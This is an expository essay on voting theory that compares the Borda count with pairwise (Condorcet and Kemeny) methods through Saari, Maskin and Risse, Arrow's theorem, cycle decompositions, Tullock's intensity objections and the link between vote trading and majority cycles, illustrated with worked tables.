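Nobody in this electorate ranks C, A, B, so there is no balanced cycle to remove. To apply Saari's premises, we have to add one. Suppose we add 150 voters, 50 each with the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC. Then 50 of the ABC voters cancel against the CBA voters, and all 49 BCA voters cancel against ACB voters. That leaves one voter with ABC, one with ACB and 50 with BAC, so B is the favourite of almost all the remaining voters. The premises do imply that B should win, but only if the 150 imaginary voters are allowed to overturn the choice of the 51 real voters who ranked A first.

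The case for B is easier to see from the ballots, where every voter ranks B first or second and 49 rank A last. The philosopher Michael Dummett defended the Borda count as a rough measure of how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, since a voter who places other candidates between B and A probably cares more about the difference than one who ranks B and A next to each other.

Maskin gives a precise version of this argument. Suppose we have no prior reason to think that a voter values any one of three alternatives, A, B and C, more than the others. If the voter ranks C between A and B, the difference in value between A and B is the difference between the voter's best and worst alternatives. If the voter ranks C first or last, it is only the difference between the middle alternative and the worst or best. The difference between A and B is therefore larger, on average, when C is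 ranked between them.

However, this compares gaps within one person's ranking. It does not show that one voter who ranks B two places above A should offset two voters who rank A one place above B, as the Borda count assumes. The ballots would be the same if electing B made each of the 51 worse off by 10 and each of the 49 better off by 2, a net loss of 412 for the group.

### Extra candidates and insincere rankings

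If C withdraws from this election, A beats B 51 to 49. C's candidacy therefore changes the winner from A to B, although every voter prefers B to C. More candidates of this kind can overcome a much larger majority. Suppose 90 voters rank A first and B second, and 10 rank B first and A last. If there are nine other candidates and every voter ranks them all below B, B beats A by ten points.

A party could exploit this by nominating several people. Suppose 54 voters support the Reds and 46 the Blues, and everybody ranks each party's candidates in the same order:

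| Red candidates | Blue candidates | Points for the top Red | Points for the top Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 1 | 2 | 108 | 146 |
| 2 | 2 | 208 | 192 |
| 2 | 3 | 262 | 292 |

Each party can keep responding to the other by adding a candidate. Crooked Timber's *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) describes this escalation and argues that the only remedy is to restrict who may stand, which amounts to a first round of voting. But the tactic depends on voters agreeing about the order of the party's candidates. If each party's voters split evenly over which of two Blues is better, each Blue gets 96 points and the single Red wins with 108.

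Dummett answered that a method that uses other candidates to measure intensity will naturally respond when the candidates change. In his view, calling this a fatal defect in effect assumes that majority preferences should decide. His answer explains why the effect follows from the method's purpose, but it is less reassuring when a party chose the extra candidates to influence the count. Under pairwise voting, by contrast, a newcomer can displace a Condorcet winner only by beating or tying with that candidate.

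Voters can also change a Borda result by ranking a strong rival last. Maskin compares two profiles to show how the position of a third alternative matters, and the same numbers illustrate this tactic:

| Ballots | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 ABC, 55 BAC | 145 | 155 | 0 |
| 45 ACB, 55 BAC | 145 | 110 | 45 |
| 45 ACB, 55 BCA | 90 | 110 | 100 |

If the first row shows voters' sincere rankings, A's supporters can make A win by ranking B last, even though 55 per cent of voters put B first. B's supporters can respond by ranking A last. B then wins again, but C, whom everyone likes least, is only ten points behind. A few sincere supporters could be enough to elect C. For example, if 48 voters submit ACB, 48 submit BCA and four submit CAB, C wins with 104 points to A's 100 and B's 96.

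Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, replies that every reasonable method is open to manipulation, and that among positional methods, manipulation is least likely to succeed under the Borda count. He attributes this to the equal steps between its points, which leave fewer close results for insincere ballots to overturn. He adds that with seven candidates, plurality allows over 10⁵⁰ times as many inconsistencies between the rankings of different sets of candidates as the Borda count does. These are good reasons to prefer the Borda count to plurality, but they do not show whether it is better than pairwise voting. In the table above, A's supporters could not defeat B in a pairwise vote however they ranked C.

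### Risse's objections and Saari's replies

The philosopher Mathias Risse has written the most detailed criticism of Saari's argument. The exchange began when Saari responded in the journal *Ethics* to an article by Risse on majority voting. Risse answered in *Democracy and Social Choice* (2003) and again in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005). His "multiplicity thesis" is that several methods can be reasonable in the same situation, so some losing candidates would have won under another reasonable method. He does not claim that Condorcet's approach is best.

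Risse defends a rule that the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959. The rule chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, so it gives an answer even when majorities cycle. Saari (2022), in *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, Voting Theory, and the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, gives an example of such a cycle. With 25 voters for ABC, 23 for BCA and 22 for CAB, A beats B by 47 to 23, B beats C by 48 to 22 and C beats A by 45 to 25. Kemeny's rule chooses ABC, which agrees with 47 + 48 + 25 = 120 preferences, compared with 116 for BCA, 114 for CAB and fewer than 100 for each of the others. The Borda count gives the same ranking, with 72 points for A, 71 for B and 67 for C.

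Risse's main objection is that removing a balanced cycle is neutral for the candidates' positions on the ballots but not for the pairwise votes. Removing ABC, BCA and CAB takes a first, a second and a third place from every candidate, but it also takes two votes from "A over B" and only one from "B over A". Whether someone sees a loss of information depends on whether they think an election should measure positions or support for each pairwise preference. Saari has to assume the first purpose to justify his premise, so the premise cannot persuade people who start from the second. Removing a pair of opposite rankings is neutral in both respects, which is why Kemeny's rule ignores such pairs too.

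Young's work, which Risse discusses, also suggests that the two methods serve different purposes. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability, somewhat above one half. Kemeny's rule then finds the ranking most likely to be correct as a whole, while the Borda count finds the candidate most likely to be best, at least when that probability is close to one half.

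Risse also rejects Saari's argument about cyclic voters, which rests on the fact that pairwise totals cannot distinguish the three-voter cycle from an electorate that includes people with cyclic preferences. Risse replies that if people submit rankings, we know none of them has cyclic preferences. The Borda count requires rankings, so its supporters cannot object to a rival method for a problem that arises only when voters don't submit rankings.

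In *Which is better* (2006), Saari replied that the Borda count can handle cyclic voters, because a candidate's Borda total is the sum of the candidate's pairwise votes. A cyclic voter gives each of three candidates one point, so they tie. Saari and Katri Sieberg had used this property to analyse engineering decisions with cyclic data. Risse was therefore wrong to say the Borda count cannot apply to such voters. But his other point still holds, because the ambiguity in the pairwise totals disappears once we can see the rankings.

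Another of Saari's examples concerns a school with more students to teach. Of 800 voters, 150 want larger classes with no pay rises or new teachers, 300 want larger classes with pay rises, and 350 want new teachers and no pay rises. In separate votes, pay rises lose by 500 to 300 and new teachers lose by 450 to 350, so the policy favoured by the 150 wins. Risse objects that neither vote is on a complete policy. In the full rankings he supplies for the voters, larger classes with pay rises is the Condorcet winner, beating new teachers by 410 to 390 and larger classes alone by 440 to 360.

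This removes the bad result, but with Risse's rankings the two methods now disagree. New teachers beat the do-nothing policy by 550 to 250, so they win the Borda count by 940 points to 850 for pay rises. The example no longer counts against pairwise voting, but it does not show which of the two popular policies the voters "really" want.

Saari also objects that a single voter can make Kemeny's rule move a candidate from first to last place. With 17,000 voters, the rankings ACB and BAC might be tied, and one extra ballot could decide between them. Risse answers that one vote can also decide the outcome under majority rule. In 2006 Saari repeated the complaint and added that Risse's use of "reasonable" lacked substance. The second criticism is fair, because the multiplicity thesis needs some standard for excluding bad methods. But even if Risse's standard is too loose, that does not show that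 only the Borda count is reasonable.

Truchon's *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation* (2006) described the controversy as still very much alive. Saari restated his case in 2022, and Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) reports a recent shift towards his side.

### Two readings of Arrow's theorem

Saari attributes Arrow's theorem to the same loss of information that causes majority cycles. A rule can meet Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it decides each pair separately, which Saari compares to government offices that never share their files. On his reading, Arrow showed only that methods built from independent pairwise comparisons are unfair, not that every voting method is.

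His example has 30 voters and six candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 10 | B, C, D, E, F, A |
| 10 | C, D, E, F, A, B |

If the agenda starts with D against E and then brings in C, B, A and F in turn, F wins the last vote by 20 to 10. Yet all 30 voters prefer C, D and E to F. Adding up the pairwise votes, as the Borda count does, gives C 120 points and F 30. The example is a strong argument against agendas but not against all pairwise methods, since Kemeny's rule would never rank F above C when every voter prefers C to F.

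On the standard reading, independence is a reasonable demand, and the theorem shows what must be given up to satisfy it. Maskin explains that independence is mainly meant to prevent vote splitting. Suppose 40 per cent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 per cent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. Under independence, Rubio's position in the rankings could not affect the order of Trump and Kasich.

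Maskin agrees with Saari that the condition is too strong, but his objection is that it prevents a rule from taking account of the intensity of voters' preferences. He proposes a weaker version that lets the group's ranking of A and B also depend on how many alternatives each voter places between them. Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this weaker condition together with several others that most standard methods satisfy. The rule must accept every profile, treat voters equally and alternatives equally, and respond positively to support. Small changes in the electorate must not cause the group to jump from strictly preferring one alternative to strictly preferring another. Finally, if separate groups all produce the same strict ranking, its top alternative must win when they vote together.

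This argument for the Borda count is stronger than Saari's in one respect, because it does not assume that a balanced cycle has no effect on other votes. But it still assumes that the number of alternatives between A and B matters, while their identity and order do not. Maskin's claim that his condition rules out spoilers also depends on his definition of a spoiler as a candidate who takes first places from another. In the election with 51 and 49 voters, C takes no first places and so is not a spoiler by this definition, even though A loses because C runs.

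Maskin does not conclude that governments should use the Borda count. In a primer for the Center for Effective Government, he recommends Condorcet voting over plurality, runoffs and ranked-choice voting for political elections. This recommendation is compatible with his article if intensity matters more in choosing economic policies than in electing politicians, a possibility the article allows.

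### Recent proofs linking Arrow to Condorcet

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) makes the connection between Arrow's theorem and majority cycles more exact. It builds on a proof by D'Antoni for voters who are never indifferent. D'Antoni described a ranking of three alternatives by the answers to three questions: A or B? B or C? C or A? Of the eight possible sets of answers, six are rankings and two are cycles, as in Saari's cube. Under independence, the group's answer to each question depends only on the voters' answers to that question.

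D'Antoni proved that any such rule must produce a cycle for some profile if it accepts all profiles, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Livson and Prokopenko extended this to voters who may be indifferent. They also proved that some profile must produce a cycle through all the alternatives, however many there are. This is stronger because a cycle among only three alternatives could leave a fourth that beats them all.

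These proofs support Saari's view that deciding pairs separately causes the problem, and they show that the problem affects far more than majority voting. But they do not establish that independence is the condition to give up, or that the cyclic part of a profile should be ignored.

Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, describe cycles using topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. In their model, the six rankings form a band whose two edges represent the two possible cycles. Some cycles are harmless, as in rock-paper-scissors, where nobody expects rock to beat paper just because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper. For these cycles, the band is an ordinary cylinder.

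If preferences must be transitive, a cycle is a contradiction. A over B, B over C and C over A together imply A over C, C over B and B over A, which is the reverse cycle. Livson and colleagues therefore treat the two cycles as the same and glue the edges of the band together. Because the cycles run in opposite directions, the gluing requires a twist and produces a Klein bottle, a closed surface on which one cannot consistently tell clockwise from anticlockwise. If the model includes the cycles and not just the edges, the surfaces are a sphere and a projective plane instead. Livson and colleagues use the projective plane to restate Arrow's theorem, noting that this is a reformulation and not an independent proof. The restatement gives no reason to prefer the Borda count to pairwise voting, or the reverse.

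### Vote margins as flows

Other mathematicians separated the cyclic part from the Borda differences before Saari did. Young used this separation in 1974 to characterise the Borda count, and *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) developed it into a theory of cycles. Zwicker treats the candidates as points in an electrical circuit and each pairwise margin as a current between two of them. Any pattern of such currents is the sum of a current that circulates around loops and a current that flows from higher Borda scores to lower ones.

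In the 70-voter example, the currents are 24 from A to B, 26 from B to C and 20 from C to A. Their average, 23⅓, is the circulating current. Subtracting it from each current leaves ⅔, 2⅔ and −3⅓, which are two-thirds of the differences in Borda points. A cycle appears because the circulating current is stronger than the largest current opposing it, 3⅓.

The same calculation for a single ballot shows how cycles can arise from voters who are all transitive:

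| Ballot | Circulating current | Remainder, A to B | Remainder, B to C | Remainder, C to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅔ | −1⅓ |
| BCA | ⅓ | −1⅓ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| CAB | ⅓ | ⅔ | −1⅓ | ⅔ |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each ballot has a small cyclic part, but the remainder is always large enough to outweigh it. When these three voters' ballots are added together, the remainders cancel and the cyclic parts add up. Zwicker used this decomposition to give a new proof of Sen's theorem on value restriction. Sen's condition prevents majority cycles because it guarantees that the Borda differences are large enough to outweigh the cyclic part.

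The flow model covers only pairwise margins, so it has no equivalent of Saari's reversal part and cannot explain why positional methods disagree. But it helps explain why some pairwise methods are hard to compute. Zwicker (2018) showed in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* that the cyclic part makes Kemeny's rule hard to compute. No known algorithm can find the Kemeny ranking quickly in every large election. If the cyclic part is zero, Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which requires only addition.

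Saari's 2022 paper on the travelling salesperson problem uses the same geometry to defend the Borda count. Of all the ways to give each candidate a score, Borda scores produce the pairwise margins closest to the actual ones, measured by the sum of squared differences. The Borda count is therefore a best fit to the ballots in a precise sense, but so is Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences.

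In the same paper, Saari applies the decomposition to finding the shortest or longest round trip through a set of places. The part that corresponds to Borda differences adds up to zero on any round trip, so he discards it and keeps the cyclic part. This supports Risse's point that the mathematics separates the two parts but does not determine which matters for a given purpose.

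## How the three critiques bear on one another

Saari's argument about the cyclic part also applies to elections that meet Black's condition of single-peaked preferences. Such preferences cannot produce a majority cycle when the number of voters is odd, but the cyclic part can still change the majority ranking of the alternatives.

### Single-peaked preferences and the cyclic part

Saari gives an example with 13 voters. Six rank A, B, C; six rank C, A, B; and one ranks B, A, C. Nobody ranks A last, so the preferences are single-peaked on the line B, A, C, and the median voter's favourite is A. A beats B by 12 to 1 and C by 7 to 6, and B beats C by 7 to 6, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. The Borda count gives A 19 points, C 12 and B 8, so it ranks C above B.

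Splitting the margins into their two parts shows where the difference comes from:

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic part | 7⅓ | −2⅔ | −4⅔ |
| Cyclic part | 3⅔ | 3⅔ | 3⅔ |
| Actual margin | 11 | 1 | −1 |

In the basic part, C leads B by 2⅔. The cyclic part turns this into a one-vote win for B. It also reduces A's lead over C from 4⅔ to 1, but not by enough to create a cycle.

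Saari says that Black's condition tempers the cyclic part without eliminating it, but it does so only relative to the basic part. Each ballot has a cyclic coefficient of either 1/6 or −1/6, so the coefficient for *n* voters is at most *n*/6. A unanimous electorate reaches that maximum, and its preferences are always single-peaked. Black's condition therefore allows a large cyclic part but guarantees a basic part large enough to prevent a cycle.

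The Borda ranking is not obviously the better one here. The Borda count favours C over B because all six voters who prefer C place it two places above B, while six of the seven who prefer B place it only one place above C. But if A withdraws, B beats C by 7 to 6 under both majority voting and the Borda count. A's presence therefore changes the Borda order of B and C but not their majority order. The profile also contains no complete balanced cycle to cancel, because nobody ranks the candidates in the order B, C, A.

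In this example both methods elect A, but they can disagree even when preferences are single-peaked. In the earlier election where 51 voters ranked A, B, C and 49 ranked B, C, A, nobody ranked B last, so Black's condition held. The median voter's favourite was A, but B won the Borda count. Anyone who accepts Saari's argument must therefore conclude that Black's winner can be the wrong one even when all his assumptions hold.

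### Which condition is more restrictive?

Saari also claims that requiring a profile to have no cyclic part is less restrictive than Black's condition, because the profiles that qualify form a set with more dimensions. With three alternatives, the space of profiles has six dimensions. A profile with no cyclic part must have exactly half of its voters in the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and this equation reduces the dimensions to five. Black's condition requires at least one alternative that no voter ranks last, which excludes two of the six rankings and leaves four dimensions.

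Counting the profiles for particular numbers of voters shows what this comparison means:

| | 13 voters | 100 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All profiles | 8,568 | 96,560,646 | 101,340,876 |
| No cyclic part | 0 | 1,758,276 | 0 |
| Single-peaked on some line | 1,638 | 530,250 | 546,006 |

In a large electorate, only a tiny share of profiles are single-peaked or have no cyclic part. Profiles with no cyclic part outnumber single-peaked ones if the number of voters is even, but none exist if it is odd.

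If 100 voters chose their rankings at random, the cyclic part would be zero about 8 per cent of the time, and preferences would be single-peaked less than 1 time in 10¹⁷. But real voters do not choose at random. If they all see the parties on the same left–right line, none of them will rank the centre party last, however many voters there are. There is no similar reason for exactly half of them to hold ABC, BCA or CAB. The number of dimensions is therefore a poor guide to which condition real electorates are more likely to meet.

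Real electorates can have almost no cyclic part, as in the Austrian exit poll. Majority preferences can also be consistent when neither condition holds exactly. In 1969 the political scientist Richard Niemi found in simulations that cycles become rare when most but not all voters fit a common line. Feld and Grofman explain in *Partial single peakedness* that this happens because small departures from impartial culture almost guarantee a transitive majority ranking.

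### Tullock's objections to the median

Tullock criticised Black's theorem but also used it. Grandjean quotes a December 1958 letter to Black in which Tullock described his main work as "dynamics", along the same lines as Downs's book. In Tullock's road-repair model, farmers who vote on principle maintain every road at about the median standard, and he used this outcome as his benchmark.

The median works as a benchmark because each of these farmers chooses a single standard for all the roads, so the whole decision lies on one line. With 20 roads, farmers who vote only for their own roads are choosing 20 separate levels of repair, and Black's theorem no longer applies to the package.

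Tullock's *The Vote Motive*, a short introduction to public choice from 1976, praises the median model for its success in predicting such things as the size of school budgets. But Tullock adds that the median can be a poor choice if one voter feels much more strongly than the others. He imagines three people, A, B and C, voting on a police budget. To put numbers on this, suppose that B wants to spend 20, A wants 40 and C wants 60. For A and C, the loss from any other budget is the square of its distance from their favourite. B's loss is five times as large for the same distance:

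| Budget | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 |
| 30 | 100 | 500 | 900 | 1,500 |

A and C both vote for 40, although 30 would reduce the total loss by 900. Tullock says that the median is not Pareto optimal, meaning that somebody could gain without anybody else losing. This is true only if B can compensate the others. B would gain 1,500 from the lower budget and could pay A and C the 600 they would lose between them. Without such payments, any move away from 40 makes A worse off, so the median is Pareto optimal.

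Tullock accepts that the median roughly minimises total disappointment if people with strong feelings are equally common on both sides and the voters' favourites are fairly symmetrical. In the example, if B lost no more than the others for the same distance, 40 would be the best budget.

Tullock's objection about intensity applies even when Black's condition of single-peaked preferences holds. Public projects in a single city are an extreme case. Tullock supposes that one would bring Durham £100 million and cost every British voter £1. With 40 million voters, the benefit would be two and a half times the cost. The possible amounts to spend on Durham fit on one line, and voters' preferences can easily be single-peaked, but the median voter lives elsewhere and wants to spend nothing.

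In their chapter on simple majority voting, reproduced by Econlib, Buchanan and Tullock note that appeals to the duty to vote can make this problem worse. Such appeals bring in people who hardly care about the result, and even the slightest preference can decide the vote.

Tullock also objects that a government decides many issues, which need not fit on one line. *The Vote Motive* considers spending on police and fire services together. Tullock expects two competing parties to stay close to the centre, but he assumes that voters' favourites are evenly spread over the two dimensions. As in his 1967 argument, this symmetry gives the electorate a centre that can win. He leaves the problem of majority cycles to specialists, warning in a footnote that a new discovery might invalidate "the whole idea of democratic government".

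Three parties do not stay together even when the electorate is symmetrical, because a party that moves outwards can gain more voters near the edge than it loses in the centre.

### Profitable trades imply a majority cycle

If a majority can gain by trading votes, that is evidence of a majority cycle. This contradicts Buchanan and Tullock's 1962 suggestion that vote trading removes the problem of cycles. In *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox*, Miller traces versions of this result to R. E. Park in 1967, Joseph Kadane in 1972 and Joe Oppenheimer at about the same time. Bernholz (1973) proved it for two issues with two options each in *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities*, and Thomas Schwartz published another version in 1977.

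Suppose three voters must decide on two bills, X and Y. Voter 1 gains 4 from X and loses 1 from Y. Voter 2 loses 1 from X and gains 4 from Y. Voter 3 loses 2 from each:

| Bills passed | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X alone | 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Y alone | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 |

Without trading, both bills fail by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 can each gain 3 by agreeing to pass both, so a majority prefers passing both bills to passing neither. But voters 2 and 3 prefer passing neither to passing only X, and voters 1 and 3 prefer passing only X to passing both, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

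Miller's general proof assumes an odd number of voters who are never indifferent between two packages and who have separable preferences, meaning that each voter judges every bill independently of the other bills. If a package goes against the majority on some bill, changing only that bill's result gives a package that a majority prefers. Every package other than the one in which the majority gets its way on every bill therefore loses to another.

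If a majority can gain by trading votes, the package chosen without trading also loses to another. Every package then loses to some other one, and because the number of packages is finite, there must be a cycle, as in Greenberg's proof. Conversely, if every package loses to another, so does the one chosen without trading, and some majority could gain by coordinating its votes.

Miller extends the proof to issues with more than two options. Majorities may rank the options on each issue consistently and still have cyclical preferences over the packages. In the two-bill example, each vote is between yes and no, so neither vote can produce a cycle on its own.

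The assumption of separable preferences matters. Suppose voters 1 and 2 want a library building and its staff together, but would rather have neither than only one. They can agree to approve both, and no majority will want to undo the decision, because a majority ranks that package first.

It also matters that a majority gains from the trade. Two people in a larger group can profit from trading even if there is no cycle:

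| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill X | +4 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bill Y | −1 | +4 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Both | +3 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Without trading, each bill fails by three votes to two. If voters 1 and 2 support each other's bills, both pass by three to two, although three of the five voters would prefer neither. Passing neither is the Condorcet winner, and the losers can restore it with their own trade, in which voter 3 stops supporting X and voter 4 stops supporting Y. The theorem therefore applies to trades that benefit a majority, not to every deal between two voters.

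### Can trading still make decisions stable?

The theorem means that Black's solution and majority vote trading cannot both apply to the same choice of package. A majority can gain by trading only when no package is a Condorcet winner. Every package it could agree on then loses to some other package, so trading cannot remove the cycle.

Vote-trading agreements are inherently unstable. In the two-bill example, once both bills have passed, voter 3 can propose repealing Y. Voter 1 would gain from the repeal, so voter 1 has a reason to break the agreement with voter 2. Miller's *Logrolling* makes the same point about larger coalitions. Legislators outside the coalition can propose cancelling one or a few projects, which benefits everyone except the people those projects serve.

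Tullock drew a different conclusion from the outsiders' ability to make offers. In *The Vote Motive*, he expects bargaining over American highways to give almost every state some roads, because a state in danger of being left out can accept fewer miles or offer its votes on another matter. He says that Switzerland built its national roads largely through such bargains, and that the network was badly disconnected because even mountain cantons had to receive a few miles. Bargaining may therefore produce a predictable pattern of spending, but a majority could still gain by cancelling some of the roads, so another proposal could defeat it.

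Whether an agreement lasts also depends on how the legislature votes. If X comes first and passes with the votes of voters 1 and 2, voter 1 would gain by breaking the promise to support Y. Voter 1 may keep the promise anyway if voter 2's support will be useful again next year. The legislature can also combine X and Y in one bill and forbid amendments. The members then choose between both and neither, and the bill passes.

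Tullock's 1981 claim that vote trading explains why legislatures are stable could still be true in a weaker form. Trading can help prevent a voting cycle, but it does not remove the preference cycle, so stability depends on whatever stops members from acting on those preferences.

We also can't tell from a cycle whether the trade was good. Suppose voter 3 loses 4 from each bill instead of 2. No voter's ranking of the four packages changes, so the majority cycle is the same. But passing both bills now gives the group a total loss of 2 instead of a gain of 2. Even the trade described earlier, which stopped a measure that would have caused one voter a loss of 100, involved a cycle. In that example, Q alone beat P alone, both measures together beat Q alone, and P alone beat both. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, review the theoretical work on this question and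 remark on the surprising lack of a clear answer.

### Voting on one issue at a time

In *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole* (2001), Saari and Katri Sieberg asked which combinations of ballots could have produced a given set of results in votes on separate issues. Different combinations can produce the same totals, just as they can produce the same pairwise tallies.

For example, suppose three voters each support two of three proposals:

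| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Voter 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Result | passes 2 to 1 | passes 2 to 1 | passes 2 to 1 |

All three proposals pass, although no voter supported all three. The same totals could come from two voters who support everything and one who opposes everything. If the single "no" vote on each proposal is equally likely to come from any of the three voters, independently of the other proposals, the chance that no voter supported all three is 6/27, or 22 per cent.

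The three-voter cycle has the same form, with the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" in place of the proposals. Voter 1's answers give the ranking A, B, C; voter 2's give B, C, A; and voter 3's give C, A, B. A majority agrees with each statement, but no voter with a transitive ranking could agree with all three. Saari and Sieberg also apply the idea to Simpson's paradox, in which one treatment can do better than another in each of two groups of patients but worse when the groups are combined.

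*A Geometric Approach to Paradoxes of Majority Voting in Abstract Aggregation Theory* (Eckert and Klamler, 2009) extends Saari's cube to other problems of this kind, including Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters are on the losing side on most issues, and judgment aggregation, in which a group votes on logically connected statements. For example, three judges may agree that a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that there was a contract, and the third finds no contract but thinks the defendant's actions would have broken one. A majority accepts each point, but two of the three judges reject liability. Eckert and Klamler decompose the profile to find restrictions that rule out such results.

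### Lost information and lost intensity

If voters mark all their choices on one sheet, the ballots already contain the information Saari says is missing, and the group only has to keep each person's answers together when it counts them. The ballots don't contain the information Tullock says is missing, because a yes or no does not show how much the voter cares.

In the example with three proposals, suppose each voter gains 3 from every proposal they support and loses 5 from the one they oppose. When all three pass, everyone is 1 better off than if none had passed. If the loss is 7 instead, everyone is 1 worse off. The complete ballots are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from Saari's information whether passing the whole package was a good decision.

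The two-bill example leads to the same conclusion when we use full rankings. If the options are X alone, both bills and neither, the three voters' rankings form a balanced cycle, which Saari treats as a tie. But passing both bills has the highest total value if voter 3 loses 2 from each bill, while passing neither has the highest if voter 3 loses 4 from each. Adding Y alone as a fourth option breaks the tie in the Borda count. If X alone and Y alone share the points for voter 3's middle places equally, passing neither wins with 5 points, against 4.5 for each bill alone and 4 for both. The Borda count makes the same choice whether voter 3 loses 2 or 4 from each bill, although passing neither has the lowest total value in the first case and the highest in the second.

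If voters could honestly report money values, and their preferences were separable, the group could maximise total value without linking each voter's answers across issues. If voter 3 loses 2 from each bill, bill X is worth 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 to the group, and so is Y. Approving every bill with a positive total passes both, which is the best package. If voter 3 loses 4 from each bill, each is worth −1, and the group correctly rejects both.

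When preferences are not separable, the group needs both kinds of information. Suppose a library building and its staff would each cost a voter 2, and the voter would get a benefit of 10 from having both but none from having only one. The building is then worth 8 to the voter if the group also hires staff, and −2 if it does not. No single value for the building is correct in both cases, so the voter has to report values for whole packages.
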